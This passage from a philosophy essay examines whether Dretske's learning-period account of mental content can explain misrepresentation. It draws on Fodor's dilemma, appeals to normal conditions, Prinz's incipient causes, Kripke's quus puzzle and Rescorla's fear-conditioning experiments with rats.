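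That verdict may be right for a small child who has never been told that two kinds of thing exist, but an adult often knows there is a difference before she can see it. Cummins imagines a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise by catching shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one, but she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. Cummins holds that the state her training produced means "mouse", though shrews caused it in every lesson. Dretske could reply that he was only explaining elementary concepts learned from examples, and that Broomhilda relies on other beliefs about mice and potions. This is a fair reply, but it means that those other beliefs, which already have content, make it possible for her to be wrong, and they can't do this for a child's first concepts.

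### Children's early words

In the preface that Slater quotes, Dretske said that studies of children might prove parts of his analysis wrong. Children's first words seem the natural place to look. Toddlers often apply a word too broadly, which psychologists call overextension, so for a while "dog" may also cover horses and cows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes children struggling through correct and incorrect uses of a word before, perhaps, settling on the correct one, and says that trying out a meaning and straightforwardly using it are "thoroughly intermingled".

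A two-year-old says "dog" to ask for the dog or to complain about it while her parents are still correcting her use of the word. If she shouts "dog" and runs away from a goat, she is using the word in earnest. Dretske's account requires her to finish learning the word before she uses it that way, but she does both at once.

The child's words are less useful as evidence about what her mental states mean. A word is correct if other speakers would use it the same way, so "dog" is the wrong word for a horse whatever the child is thinking. She may have a state that covers both animals, in which case her thought is true and only the word is wrong. She may see that the horse is a different animal but have no other word for it. Or she may have a state that means dog and have mistaken the horse for one, and only then is she misrepresenting anything.

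When a child calls a horse "dog", a simple test could rule out some explanations. Someone could set out a row of toy animals and ask her to find the dog. If she picks the dog every time, she probably knew that the horse was something else. If she picks the horse just as readily, she may have a wide concept that includes horses, or she may be misapplying a narrow one that covers only dogs. The test can't distinguish these two possibilities, which are the ones that matter to Dretske. Counting children's errors therefore can't show when learning ends, because we would have to know what a child's state means before we could count any use of it as an error.

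The encyclopedia also describes a learner as considering hypotheses about what a symbol means. This could fit a child working out what an English word means, since she already has thoughts in which to make her guess. But it can't explain how her first mental states get their content, because the guesses would already need content.

### States that nobody learned

For Dretske, a brain state gets its information-carrying role from learning. A state that an animal is born with has no learning period, so on his account it has no such role and no content that could be false.

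The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case in which some rabbits are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near, which makes the rabbits freeze. Suppose a fallen log sets off these neurons in one rabbit, and it freezes. It is natural to say that the rabbit has mistaken the log for a dog. But the rabbit had no learning period, so on Dretske's account it has made no mistake.

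Fodor thought this was bad for both him and Dretske. He wanted to allow for innate information that could be false. Cummins makes a similar point about the computational theory of cognition, which explains thinking as computation over inner representations and treats a great deal as innate. The problem for Dretske, Fodor said, was that it implied a basic division between natural representation, such as tree rings, and the states of minds.

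Dretske might have accepted this division. He had already denied that the device that plays tones at different speeds has beliefs, partly because it can't learn, so he could answer that learning separates a believer from a gauge. But then the frightened rabbit would count as a gauge. A second rabbit might have learned about dogs from experience, yet have neurons that respond to the same things and make it freeze in the same way. If a log frightened both rabbits, only the one that had learned would be mistaken.

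### Evolution in place of a teacher

One remedy is to appeal to natural selection instead of learning. Suppose that the dog-sensitive neurons first appeared through a chance mutation. Dogs caught fewer of the rabbits with these neurons, so those rabbits left more offspring and the neurons spread. One can then say that the neurons have the function of registering dogs and misfire when a log sets them off. The process involves only variation, inheritance and survival, so it seems to meet the naturalistic condition.

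In 1984 Fodor himself leaned towards natural functions. He noticed that people are sure a voltmeter registers voltage, even if corrosion on its terminals makes it read zero, because they know what a voltmeter is for. An instrument has a purpose only because somebody intended it to, but he hoped that the mechanisms of thought could have purposes that nobody intended.

Unlike learning, the selection that shaped a rabbit's neurons took place before the rabbit was born, so the rabbit's own mistakes can't change what those neurons mean. But the same problem arises for the species, because selection, like learning, has no clear end. Suppose that freezing originally saved rabbits from dogs, and that for the last fifty generations it has saved them from foxes too. Whether the neurons now mean "dog" or "dog or fox" depends on how much of that history counts.

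Dretske would also have to give up the claim that content comes from information as he defines it. A teacher can make sure that a child sees real birds in good light, but nobody controlled the conditions in which rabbits evolved. A rabbit that freezes needlessly loses a little grazing time, while one that fails to freeze may be killed. Selection could therefore favour neurons that fire at nine harmless logs for every dog. The probability of a dog, given the firing, would then have been only 0.1 throughout the period in which the neurons acquired their function. The neurons would never have carried the information that a dog was present, so their content could not come from information they once carried.

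Selection also leaves the content somewhat indefinite. Rabbits that froze at anything that looked like a dog would have survived just as well, so the neurons might mean "dog look-alike". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who defend evolutionary theories of content, reply that avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' success, because dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't. Nicholas Agar responds that the best explanation might then mention predators of a certain kind, and not dogs.

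Dretske met the same difficulty in a 1986 paper, and Cummins describes his example. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round, so a southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Its magnets misrepresented the direction if their function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, but they were accurate if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because in their home waters the field always led them away from the oxygen.

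There is also a limit to what selection could have shaped. Fodor thought it might have made the brain larger, folded its surface more tightly or set aside a region for recognising faces, but he doubted that it could have settled which things trigger particular mental representations. The encyclopedia adds that if selection had fixed the content of every concept, people would be born with ideas of skyscrapers and movie stars. For this reason many philosophers prefer to say that states acquire their functions during an individual's development. A theory could use evolution to explain the rabbit's neurons and learning to explain the child's concept of a bird, but the child's learning period would still need an end.

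## What if a misleading case had turned up during the lessons?

Dretske would face Fodor's main objection even if he could say exactly when learning ends. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor supposes that only the right things cause the new state during training, that the training sets up a lawful connection between those things and the state, and that it ends at a definite moment, when "a whistle blows (or whatever)". He argues that the training still doesn't settle what the state means, because its content depends partly on things that the pupil could have met during training but didn't.

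Fodor first gave the argument in 1984, using letters instead of examples. He returned to the disjunction problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987), where he first offered his own solution, and in *A Theory of Content* (1990), where the misleading case is a cat on a dark night. In *Naturalizing Meaning* (2008), a thesis on Fodor's theory, Rønning reconstructs the 1990 version as a dilemma.

### The dilemma

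Suppose a pupil acquires a state D from lessons about dogs, and only dogs cause tokens of D during those lessons. A month later she sees a cat in the dark, and it causes a token of D. Dretske needs that token to have the content "dog", so that it is false.

1. Any course of lessons is finite, so the pupil meets only some of the things that could cause D.
2. The information that D carries depends on laws, and laws cover what would have happened as well as what did happen. So the content that D gets from the lessons depends on what would have caused it there, as well as on what did.
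3. The pupil met no cat on a dark night during the lessons. If she had met one, either it would have caused D or it wouldn't.
4. Suppose it would have. Then the lessons connected D with dogs and with cats on dark nights, and the most specific information that D carried was that something was one or the other. That is D's content, so the token a month later is true.
5. Suppose it wouldn't have. Then D means "dog". But if a cat on a dark night could not cause D during the lessons, there is no reason to think that it could do so afterwards, and the pupil never makes the mistake.
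6. Either way, a cat on a dark night never causes a false token of D.

Longer lessons would not let Dretske avoid step 1. In a 1990 passage that Rønning quotes, Fodor pointed out that no finite training can show a pupil an example of every property. However many dogs, cats and foxes the teacher brings in, she will leave out some animal, angle or kind of weather.

Dretske can't easily reject step 2 either, because his own definition of information requires a lawful connection. He also relied on an untested case when he said that a pupil who learns "water" only from XYZ, an imaginary look-alike of water, has a concept that covers H2O too. Fodor raised that case to show "how much the counterfactuals count" in Dretske's theory.

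The learning period was supposed to solve the disjunction problem by excluding later causes from what determines a state's content. In the earlier example, birds caused all 100 tokens during the lessons, and the five airplanes came afterwards. Step 4 makes airplanes part of the content again, even though none appeared in the lessons, because an airplane would have set off the child's state if she had seen one then.

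### Mistakes the pupil would have made all along

Step 5 is weaker than step 4. Rønning argues that if cats on dark nights could not cause the state during the lessons, only dogs can ever cause it, so all its tokens are true. This doesn't follow, because the pupil might change after the lessons. Suppose her eyesight was sharp enough at ten to tell a cat from a dog by starlight, but at seventy it no longer is. A cat that would not have caused D during her lessons now causes it. D got the content "dog" during the lessons, so the token is false, as Dretske wanted.

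Fodor's 1984 paper contains no argument like step 5. Fodor says only that the misleading case would "presumably" have set off the state during the training, and then that we can stipulate this. He is entitled to do so because he needs only one ordinary kind of mistake that Dretske can't explain. An animal that fools a pupil the week after her lessons end would usually have fooled her the week before. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the pupil meets a fox immediately after she graduates, and we consider what would have happened if she had met it just before, when nothing about her was different.

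Dretske's account therefore allows for some mistakes but excludes most everyday ones. A woman who has become worse at recognising dogs can have false beliefs about them, but a woman who could never tell a dog from a cat at night can't, because her state covered both from the start. Everyday mistakes mostly come from limits in the learner's eyesight and training that were already there during the lessons. Slater also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not show that the laws of nature leave room for misrepresentation.

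### Holding the lessons in good light

Another way to resist step 5 starts from Dretske's claim that a teacher takes special care to give the pupil a strong signal, so a proper lesson about dogs takes place in good light and at close range. If a cat had turned up in such a lesson, the pupil would have seen it clearly and would not have taken it for a dog. D therefore means "dog". But a cat can still cause D on a dark night, which contradicts the assumption in step 5 that whatever can't cause D in the lessons can't cause it anywhere.

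This looks like the best escape for the proposal, and it makes error possible without requiring the pupil to change. But learning now does very little to determine what D means. The restriction to good light excludes cats from D's content, and it would exclude them at any other time. Suppose one girl has a week of lessons left and another finished a year ago, and that in good light only dogs cause D in either of them. If only causes in good light count, D means "dog" in both girls, and it makes no difference when the learning period ends. Fodor's objection about the date of that boundary then no longer applies, but there is also no longer a reason to talk about a learning period. On the revised proposal, a state means whatever causes it in normal conditions. Dennis Stampe had already suggested something similar in 1977.

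A defender might try to keep a role for the lessons by saying that normal conditions are whichever conditions the learner learned in. This definition uses no semantic words, because it picks out the conditions by their place in her history. But children learn "dog" in all sorts of conditions, including in parks at dusk and from the back seats of moving cars. If all of these count as normal, then "dog" also applies to the foxes and cats that the child would have mistaken for dogs in them. If only the clear views count, we need a reason for choosing them, and the obvious reason is that those are the views in which she can tell that something is a dog.

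### Fodor on normal conditions

Fodor noticed in 1984 that all the causal theories he was discussing, including his own, appealed to normal conditions. On such a theory, a state represents whatever is necessary and sufficient to cause it in normal circumstances, and tokens that occur in other circumstances can be false. He thought that anyone who says this has to explain, without using semantic words, what makes circumstances normal, and show that appealing to normal circumstances solves the disjunction problem.

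Fodor's example of the coin in his pocket shows why the explanation is hard to give. Metal expands when it warms, so the coin's diameter varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays the same, and with his body temperature if the air temperature stays the same. We could say that the coin represents the air temperature and that a steady body temperature is one of the normal conditions, in which case a fever makes the coin misrepresent the air. We could equally say that it represents his body temperature and that a steady air temperature is one of the normal conditions. Nothing about the coin favours either description. We don't have this difficulty with a thermometer, because we know what thermometers are for. Fodor concluded that we are sure which conditions are merely normal only when we are already sure of a purpose.

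He adds in a note that someone could say the coin represents a combination of the two temperatures. The diameter would then match what it represents perfectly, so the coin would never be wrong.

In the dog lessons, the light and the dog both help cause D. If we count the light as a normal condition and the dog as what D represents, we treat them differently, as we did with the air and the body. This is natural, since the child is interested in dogs and usually not in the light. But Dretske wanted to use information to explain what her state is about, and here we use our knowledge of what her state is about to pick the cause.

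Even if D means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to think that it means "dog" in the dark. Fodor made this point with Stampe's tree rings, where an appeal to normal weather shows only what the insects' marks would have represented in that weather. An appeal to good light shows even less about the cat, because in good light the cat would not have caused D at all, so there is no normal version of this token whose content it could share. We can say that D keeps one content in all conditions, but the theory had to establish this, and "dog or cat" fits what happens in the dark.

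Fodor also doubted whether the insects' marks were tree rings. If wind traced the words of an English sentence in the sand, he says, the marks would not be a sentence, let alone a false one, and the only reason is that nobody meant anything by them. This objection seems weaker against Dretske. Something may need a certain history to be a tree ring or a sentence, but Dretske's state types are patterns of neural activity, and a neuroscientist could identify another occurrence of the same pattern without knowing what it meant.

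Fodor thought a purpose would connect the normal tokens with the others. He imagines that tree rings are Mother Nature's calendar, and that she sometimes draws one when she is a little tipsy. The badly drawn ring would misrepresent the tree's age because she made it to do the same job as the rest, while the insects' marks would represent nothing. He admits that this story depends entirely on the words "supposed to", which is why he hoped to rely on purposes that nobody intended.

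### Mistakes in broad daylight

Any theory that relies on content-fixing situations, including a theory of normal conditions, implies that nobody makes mistakes in those situations. Fodor was prepared to accept this, and he recognised that it brought him back to verificationism, which he described as the doctrine that truth is what we would believe in the best circumstances for finding out. He argued that the doctrine is compatible with a world that exists independently of what anyone believes.

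The result is harder to accept in a particular case. Suppose a shop has a stuffed dog in its window. It is noon, the glass is clean, and a child standing a yard away thinks the dog is real. On the theory of normal conditions, her state represents stuffed dogs as well as real ones, so she has made no mistake. One could reply that conditions are not normal unless she can touch the dog and watch it move. But a good enough robot dog would pass that test, and the list of conditions would have to grow until it ruled out everything that could fool her.

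The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case, in which someone confuses foxes with dogs even when she sees them well. It suggests that she may have no concept of a dog, only one that covers the whole dog family. This is plausible for foxes, which are quite like dogs, but much less plausible for toys.

In *Covariance II*, Cummins gives a reason to think that no list of physical conditions would be enough to rule out mistakes. On the computational view of the mind, a cat causes the state that means "cat" only if the perceiver attends properly and draws the right inferences from what she already knows. The conditions would therefore have to mention her attention and knowledge, and explaining these would again appeal to representations with content. Cummins reports that Fodor himself favoured idealizing to the best conditions only briefly.

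Even perfect perception would not be enough, because thoughts cause other thoughts. Boghossian describes an objection of Fodor's in which someone's thoughts about horses lead her to think about cows. No cow caused the thought about cows, yet she has made no mistake, and her mind is working as it should. Someone may also ask the pupil in broad daylight what kind of animal is called Fido, and the question will cause a token of D. If D means whatever causes it in good light, it means "dog or question about Fido". By the time Fodor raised this objection, he had given up on content-fixing situations altogether, because he thought that a state can have all sorts of causes, even in the best conditions, without changing its meaning.

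### The teacher would have corrected her

In the 1984 paper, Fodor considers a different reply on Dretske's behalf. Even if either a dog or a cat would have caused D during the lessons, the teacher would have corrected the pupil only when the cause was a cat. One could then say that D means "dog" because the teacher would have disapproved of any token not caused by a dog.

This reply keeps the lessons at the centre of the account and captures something true about how people learn words. But Fodor thought that neither he nor Dretske could accept it. Dretske's basic principle was that a state gets its content from its connection with the things that cause it. On this reply, that connection can be the same for dogs and cats, and the content comes from the teacher's intention to reward only one of them. Fodor himself objected that the naturalistic condition forbids explaining content by anybody's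 intentions, including the teacher's.

Perhaps the feedback matters more than the teacher's intention. A smile or a biscuit is a physical event. One might say that D means whatever would have caused D during the lessons and brought a reward. This definition uses no semantic words, and it doesn't require a teacher, since a machine could hand out the biscuits.

But the teacher can make mistakes too. On a dark night the cat may fool her as well as the pupil, and then she will smile when the pupil says "dog". If we describe only the causes of her smiles, the pupil's state means "dog or cat that would fool the teacher". We can't exclude those smiles on the grounds that the teacher was wrong, because "wrong" is a semantic word, and to apply it we would need to know the content of the teacher's own state. She may have learned from another teacher, but a chain of teachers has to start with somebody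 whose states got their content in some other way. Replacing her with a machine doesn't help, because the machine will reward whatever trips its sensor.

Some feedback does not need a teacher. Suppose a chick pecks at seeds and small pebbles, and only the seeds feed it. If an unfamiliar kind of pebble had turned up, the chick would have pecked at that too but gained nothing. Feedback described in purely causal terms thus separates two things that would both have caused the same state, so the chick can mistake a pebble for a seed. This seems to improve on the lessons alone. But a pellet of nourishing paste would have fed the chick just as well as a seed, so its state seems to mean "food" and not "seed". It is also hard to see how this would work for a child's concept of a daffodil, since confusing daffodils with tulips has little effect on a child unless other people care about the difference.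 Finally, the content would no longer come from the information the state carried during the lessons, since seeds and pebbles would have caused it equally.

### Only actual causes count

If untested cases cause the trouble, a simple remedy is to ignore them. On this view, the cat on a dark night doesn't affect what D means, because the pupil never encountered one in her lessons.

Dretske can't leave out every untested case, because he needs counterfactuals to tell learning from lucky guessing. A better version comes from Jesse Prinz's book *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), which Artiga (2012) summarises. Prinz gives two conditions for a concept C to have X as its content. Laws must connect Xs with tokens of C, and an X must have been C's "incipient cause", the thing that gave rise to the concept. Artiga explains that under the first condition alone, someone's concept of water would cover anything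 that sufficiently resembles water. The second, which Prinz took from Dretske's learning period, narrows what the concept covers.

On Prinz's account, a cat can cause a false token of D. A law may connect D with cats on dark nights, but D originated with dogs, so cats fail the second condition. The result is also different for the pupil who learned "water" from XYZ. Her concept covers XYZ alone, so she is wrong if she calls a glass of H2O "water", although she couldn't tell. Many philosophers would welcome this, since they think that what our words and concepts refer to depends on the stuff we learned them from. Prinz needs no semantic words to describe a concept's origin, because it is a matter of history.

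But anything that causes a concept has many properties. The dog that first caused D also had the property of being a dog or a cat on a dark night, as every dog trivially does. So the incipient cause of D had this disjunctive property, and laws connect D with things that have it at least as well as they connect D with dogs. "Dog or cat on a dark night" therefore passes both tests.

Prinz might reply that only natural kinds can be contents, and that dogs form a kind whereas the mixture of dogs and cats on dark nights does not. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't help with kinds that always occurred together in the lessons. Suppose the pupil learned only from spaniels. Each animal that caused D was both a spaniel and a dog, and both kinds reliably cause D. If we pick the more specific kind, D means "spaniel" and the pupil is mistaken the first time she calls a poodle a dog. To get "dog" instead,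 we have to point out that poodles would have caused D too, and then an untested case is helping to fix the content after all.

Prinz's second condition may also exclude too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's theory faces an odd case in which someone applies a symbol to dogs after observing only foxes. Nobody would want to conclude that the symbol means "fox", but its incipient cause was a fox, not a dog. Broomhilda, who practised on shrews in order to catch a mouse, raises the same difficulty. A defender could say that she relied on other beliefs about mice, but it is less clear what to say about a small child who first learns "duck" from plastic ducks in the bath.

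### Only some counterfactuals count

Dretske might prefer a compromise on which some untested cases help fix the content and others don't. He used rust and air to show that a child who has learned "water" has not learned "contains oxygen", and he used H2O in the XYZ case. So he needs a rule that counts these cases but not the cat.

| What the pupil learned from | Untested case | Would it have set off her state? | What Dretske needs to say |
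|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Rust | No | Her state does not mean "contains oxygen" |
| XYZ | H2O | Yes | Her state covers H2O |
| Spaniels | A poodle | Yes | Her state covers poodles |
| Dogs of many breeds | A cat on a dark night | Yes | Her state does not cover the cat |

One possible rule is that untested cases can only narrow the content, but this excludes too much. Rust would count, because the pupil's failure to respond to it rules out a candidate, and the cat would not, because it would only add one. H2O and poodles would not count either, so the pupil who learned from spaniels would be wrong about every other breed. Lessons always leave out some variety of the thing they are about, and a pupil who could not go beyond her examples would have learned very little.

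Dretske therefore has to count the poodle but not the cat, although neither was in the lessons and both would have set off D. Likelihood doesn't justify this, since cats are out on most nights and some breeds of dog are very rare. Similarity to a spaniel doesn't either. The poodle is more like a spaniel in some respects, but a small cat in the dark may look more like one than a Great Dane does in daylight, and we would have to say which respects matter. The relevant difference is that the poodle is a dog and the cat isn't, but we can rely on it only if we already know that D means "dog", which the rule was supposed to explain.

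Dretske could also treat good light as one of the channel conditions that people hold fixed, and ignore what would have happened in the dark. But this either relies on normal conditions again or makes the content of the child's state depend on what the person describing her chooses to ignore.

### Goodman's emeralds and Kripke's sums

Fodor's argument resembles two well-known puzzles about finite samples. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s to raise a problem about prediction. A thing is grue if somebody examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So our evidence fits the prediction that emeralds we dig up after that date will be blue as well as it fits the prediction that they will be green. Goodman asked why we are justified in predicting green and not blue.

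The dog lessons have the same structure, since every dog the pupil met also fits the description "dog or cat on a dark night". But Fodor's objection differs from Goodman's problem, so Dretske can't ignore it the way a geologist can ignore Goodman's. Goodman's puzzle is about what we can conclude from limited evidence, whereas Fodor allows us to know everything about the pupil, including how she would respond to every animal she never met. That knowledge would settle whether she is disposed to call a cat on a dark night a dog. She is, which is a problem for Dretske because her mistake then becomes part of the content.

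Saul Kripke's puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is closer. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for the sum of 68 and 57, and answers 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both functions. An obvious answer is that she meant addition because she was disposed to say 125 before she was asked.

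Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Somebody who regularly forgets to carry the one will give wrong answers to many sums. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she has been correctly calculating some function other than addition, and has never got a sum wrong. Step 4 of Fodor's argument makes the same point about cats. In both cases the lessons are compatible with too many meanings, and adding the learner's dispositions settles which one she has only by counting her errors as correct.

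Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that she meant addition. Fodor, by contrast, continued to believe that D means "dog" and that some naturalistic fact makes it so. He looked for that fact in the way a learner's mistakes depend on her correct responses, a dependence he thought no lesson had to establish.

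## Do a learner's states carry the required information while it learns?

In the bird lessons described earlier, birds caused all 100 tokens of B, the state that the child acquired. But real children make mistakes while they learn. Suppose that birds caused only 80 of the tokens, and bats that she mistook for birds caused the other 20. During the lessons, the probability of a bird, given B, was then 0.8, and the probability of a bird or a bat was 1. In Dretske's sense, B therefore carried the information that something was a bird or a bat, but not that it was a bird. Giving the lessons a sharp end doesn't solve this problem, because she made these mistakes before the end, and ignoring the animals she never met doesn't solve it either, because she did meet the bats.

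Godfrey-Smith (1989) wrote in *Misinformation*, about the problem of error for theories like Dretske's, that "no other problem has hounded the theory so persistently". He described these theories as explaining content by a correlation between a state and the world, which might be causal, lawful or simply regular. A merely regular correlation can have exceptions, but in 1981 Dretske allowed only a lawful connection without exceptions. It is doubtful that a learner's states have such a connection with the things she is learning about.

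### Perfect by the end of the lessons

A defender could count only the last few lessons, after the child has stopped calling bats birds. But she would then have to be perfect, and a run of correct answers doesn't show that she is. Suppose she still mistakes a bat for a bird in one of every 20 tokens of B, on average. The chance that her next 20 tokens are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so more than a third of such pupils would get 20 in a row right even though the probability of a bird, given B, was only 0.95.

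Another defence starts from Dretske's remark that a teacher takes special care over the signals that reach the pupil. Perhaps the probability of 1 is required only of those signals. If every bird was close and well lit, the light from it carried the information that it was a bird, even when the child did not use it. B would then get its content from the signals that shaped it, however often she made mistakes.

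This seems a fair reading of the passage about special care, but it doesn't settle which content B gets. The same light also carried the information that the thing was a robin, that it was brown and that it was on a branch. Dretske picked out "bird" by asking which piece of information B itself carried after the rest was lost. If bats also set off B, that information is "bird or bat", however good the light was.

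By 1986 Dretske had defined learning so that it must be correct. In a passage that Slater quotes, he describes it as a process in which a state inside the organism comes to indicate stimuli that themselves indicate the presence of something. Anything an animal learns to treat as a sign is therefore a real sign. Slater calls a creature that learns this way the Perfect Learner, because it can never learn anything false.

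Such a creature is logically possible, but Slater objects that Dretske set out to explain how actual creatures misrepresent things, and actual creatures don't learn like this. They develop aversions to harmless foods that merely tasted unfamiliar. After a painful episode, they attack whatever provocative-looking object comes along and ignore things that could have caused the pain. They also keep avoiding something long after it stops predicting harm. Slater rejects the reply that each animal learned correctly from the world as it experienced it, because that reply relies on how the animal represents the world, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

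### What Rescorla's rats learned

Slater also used research on conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to one event because of its relation to another. In a 1985 paper that she quotes, Dretske said that the correlation between a ringing bell and somebody's presence at the door changes how a nervous system processes the sound of the bell, and he compared this to what learning theorists call contingencies.

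The psychologist Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS in Fear Conditioning*, had tested what these contingencies are. (CS stands for conditioned stimulus, here a tone.) On the traditional view, a rat comes to fear a tone because it has often received a shock while the tone was playing. Rescorla thought the rat would fear the tone only if shocks were more likely during the tone than at other times.

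In his first experiment, Rescorla trained 24 hungry rats to press a lever for food. He then removed the levers and gave the rats five daily two-hour sessions, each with twelve two-minute tones. One group of eight received 12 brief shocks a session at random moments, an average of about 2.4 of them during a tone. A second group received only the shocks from the same schedule that fell during a tone. The remaining eight rats received an average of 2.4 shocks a session, at random moments throughout the session.

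Rescorla then gave the levers back and played the tone without any shocks. His measure was A/(A + B), where A is a rat's rate of pressing during the tone and B is its rate just before. A score of 0 means the rat stopped pressing, and 0.5 means the tone made no difference. The rats that had received shocks only during the tone pressed much less when they heard it, until the effect wore off over the ten test sessions. Both other groups pressed at about the same rate during the tone as before it. Yet the rats that received 12 random shocks a session had received, on average, as many shocks during tones as the rats that became afraid. The number of times tone and shock occurred together therefore could not explain the difference.

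Rescorla's second experiment is more relevant to Dretske's account. He divided 80 rats into ten groups and separately varied the probability of a shock in a two-minute stretch with the tone and in a two-minute stretch without it. The table shows five of the groups.

| Probability of shock during the tone | Probability of shock without the tone | Difference | Effect of the tone on lever-pressing |
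|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Little or none |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Some reduction |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Larger reduction |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Largest reduction of these four groups |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Much larger reduction than in the 0.4 and 0.4 group |

The probability of a shock during the tone was at most 0.4 in all ten groups, so in Dretske's sense the tone never carried the information that a shock was coming. Many of the rats still learned to fear it. In the last group in the table, only about one tone in ten came with a shock. Those rats became much more afraid of the tone than rats that received a shock with four tones in ten but were just as likely to receive one when there was no tone.

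The rats' fear depended on how likely a shock was during the tone compared with when there was no tone. Dretske's definition includes a similar comparison, but it requires the signal to raise the probability to 1, and a rise from 0 to 0.1 was enough to make the rats fear the tone.

### Could the rats have learned from something certain?

Dretske's defender could explain the learning of some of these rats, but not all, by treating silence as a signal. If shocks came only during tones, the probability of no shock, given silence, was 1. Silence therefore carried the information that no shock was coming, and perhaps the rats learned that silence was safe. This explanation fits every group in which the probability of a shock without the tone was 0. But in three groups the probabilities of a shock with and without the tone were 0.4 and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and 0.2 and 0.1. Neither the tone nor the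 silence made a shock or its absence certain for these rats, yet on the first test day they feared the tone reliably more than rats for which the two probabilities were equal.

Perhaps the rat's state means only that a tone is playing, and fear is just the rat's response to tones. The probability that a tone is playing, given that state, could then be 1, since the rats could presumably hear the tone well enough. But the rats that learned no fear heard the same tones as the others. The groups differed only in how the tones were related to shocks, and on this suggestion that relation contributes nothing to the content of any state. So a rat that cowers at the tone when no shock is coming would not be making a mistake.

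Slater's description of the experiments differs from the published ones. Citing a 1969 article by Rescorla, she describes rats that never heard the tone without a shock, and reports that they did not learn to fear it if they also received shocks without it. The 1968 experiments included no such group, but her general point doesn't depend on this detail. The tone and the shock can each be present or absent, and she argues that learning depends on all four combinations. Dretske's definition depends only on how often the tone occurs without the shock. She gives the example of a pregnancy test that never gives a false positive but regularly misses pregnancies. A positive result would carry the information that someone is pregnant, yet nobody would call the test a reliable indicator.

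Rescorla suggested that two processes might explain how rats learn without their having to calculate probabilities. Shocks during the tone would build up fear of it, while shocks at other times would build up a tendency not to fear it, and the two might happen to cancel out when shocks are equally probable with and without the tone. In his earlier experiments on dogs, a tone that played only when no shocks came made the animals less afraid. If animals learn this way, their learning doesn't require any probability to reach 1.

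One might object that learning to fear a tone is very different from learning the concept of a bird. Dretske's account was about concepts that people learn from examples, and a rat in a conditioning box already perceives both the tone and the shock. So the experiments don't show that a child's concept of a bird rests on a loose correlation. But they do show that animals can learn from one, so successful learning is no evidence that the learner's new state ever indicated anything with a probability of 1.

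### When mistakes have unequal costs

Consequences can also favour a response that is usually unnecessary. Suppose a young animal is in state R whenever it hears a rustle in the grass. A predator causes one rustle in five, and the wind causes the rest. Running away takes 1 unit of effort. If the animal stays and there is a predator, it gets a bite that is as harmful as losing 100 units of effort. It must survive the bite to learn from it. If it stays and there is only wind, it loses nothing.

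Running therefore brings a loss of 1 every time, while staying brings an average loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. An animal that learns from consequences will come to run whenever it is in R, even though four times out of five it is running from the wind. With these losses, running is better on average whenever the probability of a predator is above 0.01. The evolved rabbits that froze at harmless logs faced a similar imbalance, but their neurons never had a learning period. Here the imbalance arises while a single animal is learning.

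More experience won't necessarily make the animal more accurate. Suppose it could pause to look and then run only from predators, but when a predator was there, it would be bitten during one pause in 20. Its average loss from bites would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1, and its average loss from running from the other predators would be 0.2 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.19. The total of 1.19 is more than the 1 unit it loses by running without looking. So the animal does better if it runs every time and never finds out what made the noise.

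The probability of a predator, given R, stays at 0.2 however long the learning lasts, so R never carries the information that a predator is near. On Dretske's definition, the most R could mean is something like "predator or wind", and the animal is never wrong. This isn't obviously wrong. Someone who leaves a building when the alarm rings may believe only that there could be a fire, and the animal's state might likewise mean "possible danger", which is true every time. The example therefore shows that learning from consequences can settle on a state even when the probability of a predator, given that state, is far below 1, but it doesn't prove that the animal makes mistakes.

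This kind of case underlies what the philosopher Nanay calls the "better safe than sorry" argument, the standard objection to the view that evolution favours animals that represent the world correctly. To generalize it, Nanay borrows Godfrey-Smith's distinction between Cartesian and Jamesian reliability. Roughly, a state has high Cartesian reliability if it seldom occurs when the thing is absent, and high Jamesian reliability if it seldom fails to occur when the thing is present. If every approaching predator makes a rustle, R has a Jamesian reliability of 1 but a Cartesian reliability of 0.2. Dretske's definition concerns only Cartesian reliability, and an animal often has to give up some of one kind to gain more of the other.

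Nanay takes a position between the two sides, arguing that correctness brings an advantage in representations that directly bring about and guide an action. The fleeing animal, for instance, needs to see where the gap in the hedge is. This might help Dretske with states that steer movement, though even there an animal could manage with a probability a little below 1. It helps less with a child's concept of a daffodil, which guides few movements that could go badly wrong.

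### Holding the conditions fixed

Dretske might also appeal to his channel conditions, such as the voltmeter's intact spring. In the Précis, he called the worry that nothing has a probability of 1 "basically skeptical in character" and referred readers to the idea of a relevant alternative. A relevant alternative is a possibility that someone must be able to rule out before she knows something.

We can attribute some of a learner's mistakes to a change in channel conditions. If a child calls a bat a bird during one lesson because she has a fever or the lamp has failed, we can treat her health and the lamp as channel conditions. We can then say that the probability of a bird, given B, was 1 while she was healthy and the lamp worked. We judge instruments this way, and it would be odd not to judge a child the same way.

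But most mistakes in lessons aren't like a snapped spring. The teacher shows the child bats because the child is likely to confuse them with birds, and corrects her when she does. Bats are therefore a relevant alternative, since the child would not need those lessons if we could ignore bats.
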